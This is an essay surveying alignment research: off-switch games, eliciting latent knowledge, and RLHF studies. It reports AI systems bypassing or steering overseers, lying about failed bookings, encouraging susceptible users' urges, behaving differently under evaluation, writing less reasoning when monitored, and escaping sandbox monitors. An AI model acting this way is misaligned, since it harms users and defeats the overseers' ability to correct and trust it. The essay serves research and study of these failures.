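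Tomasello's group gave similar tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. *Trust and Cooperation* reports that the apes and children had a very similar understanding of space, objects and causes but differed dramatically in social understanding and cooperation. Apes can predict an action from a goal, or infer a goal from an action, but Tomasello thinks that people also have *shared intentionality*. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* quotes a definition of this as collaboration that involves sharing psychological states, such as a common goal and a plan for reaching it.

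Both halves of this account have critics. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* objects that monkeys and apes live in groups to cooperate, especially against predators, and that a special explanation for one species should be a last resort. *Life history impacts* notes that the advantages people now get from cooperating can't explain why they became more cooperative than chimpanzees.

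The two accounts may also be compatible. *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (McNally, Brown and Jackson, 2012) simulated the evolution of small neural networks that faced cooperative dilemmas. The need to decide well in these dilemmas favoured greater intelligence. Intelligent strategies then created pressure for still more intelligence, which led to a Machiavellian arms race.

People can use the same social knowledge to exploit others or to learn from them. Baimel, Juda and colleagues (2021) designed an experiment around this in *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* Children aged three to seven watched an unfamiliar social interaction, and could use what they saw either to outmanoeuvre a partner later or to learn how others behave. If understanding others evolved partly for teaching and joint work, having the skill doesn't by itself show that someone will use it to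 exploit people.

### Understanding without caring

Yudkowsky treated sympathy as something evolution added to people's ability to predict each other. Some people seem to understand others well but feel little sympathy for them.

*Dissecting empathy* distinguishes *affective resonance* (feeling something of what another person feels) from *cognitive perspective-taking* (working out what they think or feel without necessarily being moved by it). Psychopathy is a disorder whose signs include shallow emotions, a lack of empathy and manipulating others for personal gain. People with psychopathy show a weaker physical response to other people's distress.

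In most people, imagining how someone else feels brings out concern for them. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned the brains of 121 male prisoners, 37 of whom scored high on a standard checklist for psychopathy. They concluded that imagining another person in pain doesn't evoke empathy in people with psychopathy.

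This doesn't seem to be because they can't tell what others feel, although the evidence is mixed. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* cites several studies in which adults with psychopathy or young people with callous and unemotional traits had no substantial difficulty judging others' feelings. In two further studies, participants made these judgements as well as anyone else but showed unusual brain activity while doing so. One of these studies measured the response of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, throughout each trial, so the unusual activity may reflect a weaker emotional reaction to the pictures rather than a different way of judging them.

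Autism is a useful comparison because autistic people can also appear uncaring. *Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010) compared boys with psychopathic tendencies to autistic boys and described different types of empathy deficit in the two groups.

These studies support premise 4 for people, because they suggest that someone can be reasonably good at modelling others without caring much about them. They don't suggest that being better at it makes people care less, since the participants with psychopathy did about as well as others at best. They also can't show how common this combination would be in AI, because psychopathy is a departure from feelings that most people have, and an AI need not start with those feelings.

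## When should a machine defer to a fallible person?

If a capable mind's restraint has to come from what it wants, designers could try to give it wants that lead to restraint. One proposal is to build a machine that wants whatever is good for a particular person but is unsure what that is. She knows something about this that the machine doesn't, so it has a reason to let her overrule it. How strong that reason is depends on how the machine models her.

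### The off-switch game

In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". But a machine with almost any goal has a reason to prevent this. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this incentive in a game between a human and a robot that is trying to maximise the human's utility.

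The robot has some action in mind and moves first. It has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass her, for example by disabling its off switch.
- It can propose the action and wait, and she then either allows it or switches the robot off.
- It can switch itself off.

If the action goes ahead, both players get U, which is what the action is worth to her. Otherwise both get 0. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot's incentive to defer, Δ, is the value of asking minus the value of the best it could do without asking:

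Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

Here E is the expected value according to the robot's beliefs, and π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U.

A rational human allows the action when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is then never negative, and that it is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. If she allows the action, it must be good for her, and if she stops it, the robot has avoided a mistake. Δ is positive even if the robot is almost sure that the action is good.

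According to a corollary, if the robot is certain what U is, asking is optimal only if the person is rational. The robot has nothing to learn from her, so any chance that she will choose wrongly is a reason not to ask.

The theorem also requires her decision to depend on U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a robot that treats her as "an ordinary part of the environment". It models her decision as a chance event in which she approves with some fixed probability p whatever the action is worth, so it learns nothing about U from her choice. Asking is then worth p × E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off.

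Whether a machine accepts correction depends on whether its model of its overseer connects her decisions with what is good for her, rather than on the type of model. A process model can include that connection, just as a rational-agent model can. If it predicts that she will stop nine out of ten actions that would harm her, the machine has a good reason to ask her.

### The apple tree

Suppose a gardening robot is considering cutting down an old apple tree that shades the vegetables. With probability 0.75, the owner would be glad to see it go, and cutting it down is worth 4. With probability 0.25, it is the tree her father planted, and cutting it down is worth −8.

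| What the robot does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Cuts the tree down at once | 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 8 = 1 |
| Asks an owner who never errs | 0.75 × 4 = 3 |
| Asks an owner who errs with probability e | 3(1 − e) − 2e = 3 − 5e |
| Asks an owner who approves three times in four, whatever the tree means to her | 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 |
| Words the request so that she always agrees | 1 |

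Asking is better than acting at once if 3 − 5e is more than 1, so the robot should ask only if e is below 0.4. At 0.4, a refusal would still leave a two-in-three chance that she would be glad to lose the tree, and the expected gain from cutting it down would equal the expected loss. Above 0.4, the robot would expect cutting the tree down to benefit her even if she refused.

The last row covers the case where the robot steers her answer. It might catch her on her way out and ask whether it may "tidy up around the vegetables". If she always says yes to this, the robot learns nothing from her answer about what the tree means to her, and the value falls back to 1, the same as if it hadn't asked. An honest question is worth 2.5 if she errs 10% of the time, so the robot has a reason to ask fairly.

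But this reason disappears at the same threshold as the reason to ask. If she errs half the time, an honest question is worth 0.5 and a loaded one is worth 1, so a robot whose only goal is her good would choose to steer her rather than consult her.

She also loses this protection if the robot has a different objective. Suppose it scores 5 for every tree it cuts down and nothing for anything else. It would score 3.75 on average by asking an owner who never errs, and 5 by asking the loaded question. The better its model of her, the more reliably it can find the wording that works. Developers who train a system to win people's approval risk giving it a similar incentive.

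### Confidence and error

The surer the robot is that she wants the tree gone, the more reliable she must be for asking her to be worthwhile. If the robot believes with probability q that she will be glad, and acting at once is better than doing nothing, it should ask only if her error rate e is below 2(1 − q)/(2 − q).

| Robot's confidence that she would be glad | Error rate above which it stops asking |
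|---|---|
| 75% | 40% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 95% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a more general version of this trade-off. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C).

P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess, so the second term is the value the robot would expect to lose if her interventions were random. In the first term, π′(U) measures how quickly she becomes more willing to allow an action as its value to her rises. The robot therefore has more reason to ask her when it is more uncertain, or when her decisions follow her interests more closely. The paper's example of a case where neither condition holds is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is certain of its task, and the toddler wouldn't know when to press an off switch.

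Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that is less confident than the evidence warrants defers more but is less useful, and the loss is larger if it has many actions to choose from.

The apple tree example uses a single error rate, which is a simplification because people may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows any pattern of errors and any beliefs about U. It treats a fallible human as a rational player whose utility function is sometimes reversed, so she then picks the worse option. The robot's best choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that she judges correctly in each case. If the owner wrongly refuses with probability r and wrongly agrees with probability s,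 asking about the tree is worth 3 − 3r − 2s. With the loaded question, r is 0 and s is 1, so asking is worth 1.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, found it artificial to describe a fallible person as someone who minimises her utility. They also objected that the robot in this model never learns what she likes. In their version, she compares pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter, and the robot infers her tastes from her noisy answers. In 1,000 simulations with 30 comparisons each, robots that kept only a single best estimate of her tastes never deferred to her, while those that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

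Even a low human error rate can remove a machine's reason to defer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant, Rob, that is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking first raises this to 40.5 if her answer is always right. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob should book without asking. Her answer could mislead Rob because she misheard the question, lied or deceived herself.

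Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. A robot that defers to Alice must do what she decides, but one that only learns from her can ignore her answer. At an error rate of 2%, Rob would lose nothing by listening to Alice, but he would book the hotel whatever she said.

A machine isn't guaranteed even to listen to a person. The theorem that free information never hurts assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, but Neth notes that exact updating is computationally intractable in general. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may also rationally avoid evidence that could mislead it.

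### Should robots be obedient?

A robot that treats its owner's refusals as possible errors may serve her better than one that always obeys. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares the two in a game where a human gives an order each round and the robot decides whether to follow it. The robot aims to maximise her reward and uses her orders as evidence of what she values.

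With a correct model, the best possible robot never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one, and it is blindly obedient only if the person giving the orders is perfectly rational. To do better than her orders, it must sometimes disobey them. In the simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it obeyed only when her order was the best one available. Less rational people had more to gain from such a robot in the end, but it took longer to learn from them.

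The results changed when the robot's model left out something she cared about. If the gardening robot knows about shade and vegetables but can't represent sentimental value, her order to leave the tree alone looks like a mistake, because nothing in the robot's model could explain it. Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features obeyed too little and could do worse than blindly obedient ones, while robots with irrelevant extra features still did better than blindly obedient ones, though they obeyed more than they needed to. A robot can't tell a person's goals from her mistakes by her behaviour alone, so it has to rely on a model of what she might care about.

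One remedy was for the robot to obey the first ten orders and check whether its model could explain them. If the model could not, the robot kept obeying. This worked well in the simulations with missing features. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that a machine that always obeys may be unsafe, but that operators shouldn't accept every refusal, because machines are sometimes wrong too.

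### When the machine's model is wrong

People want an off switch mainly for occasions when something has gone wrong inside the machine. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argued that uncertainty about human preferences gives little protection on those occasions. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a machine learns a person's goals from her behaviour.)

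In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the human's preferences. In 10% of cases, a programmer has got a sign wrong, and the robot believes that the possible −50 is +54. It then believes the risky action is better whatever her preferences are, and nothing she says can change that. In 5% of cases, the robot has this fault and the risky action is worth −50. These cases lower the expected value by 2.5, and she can never gain more than 2, so her expected value is negative whatever orders she gives.

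Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores that too. But if the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the command, she can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else. This arrangement is worth 0.9 on average.

The hard-coded rule works only if the robot can't avoid situations in which the person could give the shutdown command. If it can, a faulty robot will avoid them. The designers could offer a large reward for shutting down, but then a working robot would also shut down and be useless. They could instead match the reward the robot would expect from carrying on, but then even a tiny benefit from avoiding the button would lead the robot to avoid it. Carey preferred a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, in a machine with no incentive to remove or bypass it. He thought this was feasible but didn't show how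 to build one.

He also found a gap in the remedy of obeying the first few orders. A robot might record two different actions, such as "shut down" and "carry on", as the same one. By its own records, it would then be predicting her orders perfectly, and it would go on doing the wrong action.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the dispute over whether this kind of conditional deference is a feature, as Milli and colleagues thought, or a bug, as Carey did. It can be both, because disobeying a mistaken order is useful if the robot's beliefs are sound, but the robot uses those same beliefs to decide that the order is mistaken. Neth makes a similar point about the purpose of the off-switch game. Making the robot uncertain about human preferences was supposed to free designers from having to specify them correctly. If people can send misleading signals, designers have to get the robot's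 initial beliefs about those preferences right instead, which may be just as hard.

### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps a perfectly rational human and a machine that shares her goals.

In one example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the machine knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

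| Her system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the machine always asks, the human does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So the machine sometimes bypasses a human who makes no mistakes and wants the same thing it does.

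Being asked also gives her information, because under the better policy the machine asks only when the code is modern. If the machine could tell her which code it had, it could leave every decision to her, and the average would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues showed that letting it say a little more, though not everything, can make it defer less.

Giving her more information can have the same effect. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the machine always asks if she can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, it runs one type of code without asking. The average value rises from 1 to 4/3, but she has less control.

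Giving a person more information can lead to worse results if she doesn't consider why the machine is asking. A machine that wanted only to help her might therefore have a reason to keep her less informed. It would then be steering her, and she might object even if it shared her goals and got her a better result. Garber and colleagues note that the payoffs in their game may not include everything she cares about.

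The machine can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. A machine that learned enough about her preferences from other sources could therefore lose its reason to ask her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already warned that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt proved that a machine of this kind will respect shutdown requests under certain conditions, including that it knows what she observes and that she never requests shutdown when it isn't needed.

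### Costs, repeated decisions and fixed priorities

Asking also takes up people's time. If each question about the apple tree lowered the owner's payoff by 0.5, the robot should ask only if she erred less than 30% of the time. Benavoli and colleagues found that if communication lowers the payoff, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational person. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) combines such penalties with private information on both sides. If the machine asks and the human trusts it, they incur the penalty for asking. If she steps in, they gain the value of her correction, minus the penalties for asking and overseeing.

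In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) extended the off-switch game to a series of decisions. At each step, the machine chooses whether to act or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. She can intervene only if it asks. They proved that if the two players' incentives fit together in a particular way and asking burdens the machine, it can't benefit from acting more independently in ways that leave her worse off. They expect the designer to build in these conditions, so the theorem doesn't show that an existing machine would meet them.

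In one of their simulations, a machine had learned a route that now ran through lava. The overseer didn't know where the machine was going and could only pick at random among moves that avoided the lava. Once the machine had learned to ask near lava and the overseer had learned to step in there, the machine reached its goal without touching any lava. An overseer can thus be useful even if she knows much less than the machine about its task. The researchers also trained two language models, one playing the human, on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock, and this too reduced safety violations.

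Other researchers doubt that uncertainty about preferences is the right foundation. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting certain innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent maximising a single stream of reward can't meet all five usual criteria for accepting correction in every environment where it could be shut down, tamper with its own reward or cause a catastrophe. It proposes giving the agent several separate rewards instead, in strict order of priority, with safety above the task. Such an agent wouldn't need to trust its overseer's judgement before letting her switch it off, but its designers would still have to specify the safety rewards correctly.

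## What approval is worth once the approver has been modelled

The off-switch game shows when a machine has a reason to consult a person, but not how far she can rely on her own verdicts. A machine that predicts her well may also be able to predict her mistakes. If it can, it might get her approval for a bad plan as easily as for a good one.

### Independent audits

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant imagine that researchers have built a very capable AI system and want it to design the mass transit system for a new city. The researchers are fairly confident, but not certain, that it is safe. They run it in a sealed-off environment on data from an invented city, then on data from much stranger cities. The designs look reasonable and come with arguments and measurements in their favour. The researchers now have to decide whether to use the system for the real city.

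Kumar and Garrabrant think the value of a person's approval should depend partly on whether a system uses "human models", such as a program that predicts from an outcome's description whether a person would approve of it. Suppose the system designs a city's train network and reviewers like the design. Their approval is only a stand-in for what they want, which is a city where people can get to work. If the system knows about trains and budgets but nothing about reviewers, the design is probably good. If it also knows what reviewers like, they may like the design because the system made it to appeal to them.

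Suppose half of all designs are good, and a reviewer passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 200 designs, she passes 90 good ones and 10 bad ones, so a design she has passed is good with probability 0.9. Now suppose the system has learned what she overlooks, so that its bad designs also pass 90% of the time. She then passes 90 good ones and 90 bad ones, and the probability falls to 0.5, the same as before she looked, so her approval is no longer evidence that a design is good.

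| Share of bad designs she passes | Designs passed out of 200 | Probability that a passed design is good |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 120 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 150 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 180 | 0.50 |

From her side, the change looks like progress, because she approves of more and more designs.

The true figure could be even lower. Kumar and Garrabrant worry that a bad design that looks good may be easier to produce than a good one. If a system that aims at approval produces only one good design in five, and good and bad designs both pass 90% of the time, a design that passes has a 20% chance of being good.

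A second reviewer helps if her mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's. With the original error rates, both would pass 81 good designs and one bad one, which raises the probability that an approved design is good to almost 0.99. But if the system has learned what each of them overlooks, both would pass 81 good designs and 81 bad ones. In the discussion of Kumar and Garrabrant's essay, one person suggested building the system on some models of what people want and holding others back to test it. This is sensible, but it does little about blind spots that everyone shares.

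Kumar and Garrabrant compare the problem to an exam. If a student learns the material before the exam, her mark reflects what she knows. The more she studies past papers instead, the less likely a higher mark is to mean that she knows the subject.

The researchers can't assume the system has correctly learned that people don't want to be fooled, because the purpose of the audit was to check what it had learned. This weakens the argument that a good enough model of the reviewer would include that wish and that the system would therefore respect it.

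Avoiding human models doesn't remove the problem entirely, because developers also select for designs that pass. Suppose one in twenty versions of the system produces only bad designs, which pass each audit 90% of the time, while the other versions' designs pass half the time. If the developers discard any version that fails at least one of three audits, the bad version's share of the survivors rises from 5% to about 23%. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker, since developers apply it only when they reject something, whereas a system with a human model can apply it throughout its search for a design.

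### Reporting what the overseer would believe

The reviewer could ask the system what is wrong with its design instead of relying on what she can see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examined whether developers could train a system to answer such questions truthfully.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The owner watches through a camera but can't operate the machinery herself, so an AI does it for her. A part of the AI called the predictor takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions that lead to videos they like. But some of these actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

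To predict what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a "reporter", which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The developers train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully in harder ones.

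Training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that answer.

| What happens | What a person would conclude | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training, the diamond stays in plain view | It is there | It is there | It is there |
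| In training, a robber carries it off on camera | It is gone | It is gone | It is gone |
| Later, a robber takes it and feeds the camera a false picture | It is there | It is gone | It is there |

If the training labels contain no mistakes, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers throughout training and get the same score, so nobody can tell from the score which one training has produced. Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. If people label 1,000 cases and get ten wrong, the human simulator agrees with all 1,000 labels and the direct translator with only 990.

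The human simulator is in effect a process model of the owner, because it computes what she will believe from what she sees. It doesn't need any wish to deceive her, but an AI that searches for plans with good reports would then have a reason to choose tampering she can't detect.

More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on adding sensors faster than a powerful AI can find ways around them. They would prefer a training method that favours the direct translator even when both reporters fit the data.

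One suggestion was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator has less use for that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. The reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would think possible. Its answers would then vary with the state without being any more truthful.

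Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a general limit on such methods. A training strategy that uses feedback and depends only on how the AI behaves can't guarantee an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. The AI may instead learn to give the answers that people would judge to be true. In their example, an AI reads weather reports and answers questions about them. The developers can check its answers about temperature, rainfall and wind, which the reports contain. They can't check its answers about sunshine, which nobody measured, although the AI may be able to infer it from the rest.

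The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that dishonest AIs are likely, and it leaves room for methods that examine how an AI arrives at its answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes another approach, which is to vary the quality of oversight during training, tell the model how good the oversight is each time, and then, in use, ask for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The proposal relies on evidence that models often know more than they express. For example, they can estimate whether their own answers are right. But a model trained this way might also learn to imitate an increasingly careful human, who could still miss a well-made fake.

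### Training on people's approval

Many developers train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People rate the model's outputs, a second program learns to predict those ratings, and the developers train the model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. The standard method already includes a process model of the person who approves.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what this does to people's judgement. One model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Another wrote programs. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and ten students who could program, and paid them more for correct verdicts. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer. The students had ten minutes to judge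 each program and could run tests on it.

For the questions, the researchers tried two rewards. One imitated people's verdicts on the same kind of task, and the other came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests.

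| Task and reward | Change in how often people approved | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on the same task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers and programs were hardly more likely to be correct after training. With the first reward, people misjudged the answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. If we put the results for programs into the reviewer's calculation, and assume that half of the programs were correct and people accepted 90% of those, an accepted program would have had about a 75% chance of being correct before training and 65% afterwards.

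The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set and was much easier to recognise as faulty. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes.

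Looking inside the model didn't solve the problem either. Wen and colleagues used a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained by RLHF. The direct translator in the SmartVault example would need to find this kind of knowledge reliably.

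These raters were strangers to the model, so it could learn only what works on people in general. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the approval comes from the user, whom the model may know a good deal about. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

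In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking system failed. Users couldn't see the system's output, and they tended to rate the model badly if it admitted the error. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to make them doubt whether they wanted to travel. In another setting, users talked to the model as they would to a therapist about urges such as taking drugs. If they rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those urges.

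Few people would reward a therapist for this, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of susceptible and other users. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while treating everyone else properly. This is the best strategy for a system that maximises approval, because other users would have rated the same replies poorly.

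Such a model is hard to catch with random checks. If 2% of conversations are with susceptible users and a developer reads 50 at random, there is about a 36% chance that the developer sees none of those conversations. This model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

Williams and colleagues also let the model write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This may not be how it reached its decision, but a reviewer who read the reasoning would conclude that the model meant well.

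Williams and colleagues used programs as users, and admit that some of the programs' behaviour was unrealistic. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were real people, but they worked under tight time limits. The models in both experiments were small by current standards. Still, neither group asked a model to mislead anyone. Developers also have a commercial reason to train on users' ratings, which are free and reflect what customers like.

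### Models that notice tests

A reviewer who can't judge individual outputs might test the whole system instead, by putting it in situations where a bad system would misbehave. If the system can tell when it is being tested, it can pass by behaving well only then.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

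A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, the audit linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. For three earlier models, the figures ranged from 32% to 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how those choices changed, or by how much. If a model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, its suspicions do no harm. If it behaves better when it suspects one, a good result is weaker evidence that it will behave well in use.

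Agents can also change what they write when they know about a monitor. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when OpenAI told them that a program was monitoring them.

AISI also had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The researchers had switched off its safeguards, yet it still refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated steps. The models were asked to escape, so the test doesn't show how often they would try by themselves.

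### Filtering out the bad examples

The simplest remedy is to keep rewarding approval but remove the cases where someone approved of bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, which often reduced the harm. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the trained model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. But the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which GPT-4o-mini was worse at spotting.

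Mixing in ordinary safety training worked less well, even when it made up three quarters of the data. It improved the model's scores on the standard tests but barely changed how the model behaved with susceptible users.

Under both methods, the model still gains by influencing the user, and now it also gains by doing so in ways the filter doesn't recognise. Training can find the filter's blind spots, just as it can with other reviewers.

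### Systems that don't model people

Kumar and Garrabrant would like more research on systems that have no human models. Such a system might still gain from fooling its reviewer, but it would lack the model of her that it needed to do so. Her approval would therefore be better evidence that its work is good, just as an exam mark is better evidence of what a student has learned when the student hasn't seen the past papers.

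They also argue that a system that knows little about people can do less damage to them if its developers make a programming error. OpenAI made such an error while training GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings. A bug reversed the sign of the reward and also reversed a second sign, which kept the text fluent. While the researchers slept, the model learned to produce the kind of text that raters were told to mark lowest. If the reward had not been based on what people like and dislike, reversing its sign would not have trained the model so directly toward what they dislike.

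A very detailed model of a person might also matter morally in its own right, if it had whatever makes people matter. A system that predicts people who pursue goals might develop parts with goals of their own, though Kumar and Garrabrant think this adds only a little risk.

They also describe the difficulties. A transit system is for people, so it is hard to state the task without saying something about how people live and travel. Even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever set them. If a system could only prove theorems or arrange atoms precisely, it isn't obvious how anyone would use it to bring about a good future.

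Rohin Shah thinks of useful behaviour as a tiny region in a huge space of things a system could do. Each bit of information about what people want halves the space, so ten bits narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. On this view, the most useful systems will be those that gather and correctly interpret the most bits, so they will understand people very well. A system that avoids understanding people this well will be less useful, and Shah doubts that developers would accept that loss unless they coordinated very strongly or one of them was far ahead of the rest.

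He also objects that a ban on human models would hinder oversight. If people inspect how a system reasons and correct it, the system is likely to learn about those people to satisfy them. The ban would therefore rule out a kind of supervision that might make systems much safer. Garrabrant answers that manipulation and poor oversight are separate risks, and that far fewer people were trying to reduce the first by avoiding human models.

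Shah agrees that it would help to steer AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. That seems the most practical part of the proposal today. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in computer-generated worlds would be less likely to model people than one trained on human text and video, but the leading systems have already learned from enormous amounts of human text. Removing what they know about people would probably be harder than never teaching it to them.

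### Objectives that leave out the person

Other proposals let the system understand people but change what it gains by influencing them. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear whether any of the several approaches researchers have suggested would be enough without unrealistic assumptions.

One approach is to leave certain effects out of the system's score. Suppose the transit system scores 1 for each design the reviewer passes. She passes a bad design 10% of the time if it comes with a plain summary, and 90% of the time if the summary is written to distract her from the design's faults, so distracting her raises the expected score by 0.8. The developers could instead score each design by the chance that it would have passed with a plain summary, whatever summary the system wrote. Distracting her would then not raise the score, but replacing the bad design with a good one would still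 raise it from 0.1 to 0.9.

This removes the system's reason to write a misleading summary, but not its reason to look for faults that she would miss anyway. If some bad designs pass 90% of the time even with a plain summary, the system can score just as well by choosing those. The developers could leave out every effect that runs through her judgement, but then her judgement would no longer guide the system.

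The system would also have no reason to explain itself. If she was about to reject a good design because she had misread a map, correcting her would not raise its score. The system would have no reason to avoid misleading her by accident, either.

The developers must also decide whose reactions to leave out of the score. A transit system works by changing where people choose to live and how they choose to travel. If the score ignored every effect that depended on people's reactions, a new railway would score zero, because its benefits depend on people choosing to use it. So the developers would have to leave out the reviewer's reactions and still count the passengers', even though the reviewer may well be a passenger too.

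### Rewards the system can't influence

Another approach is to settle what counts as success before the system can influence it. The gardening robot, for example, was 75% sure its owner would be glad to lose the apple tree, which would make cutting it down worth 4.

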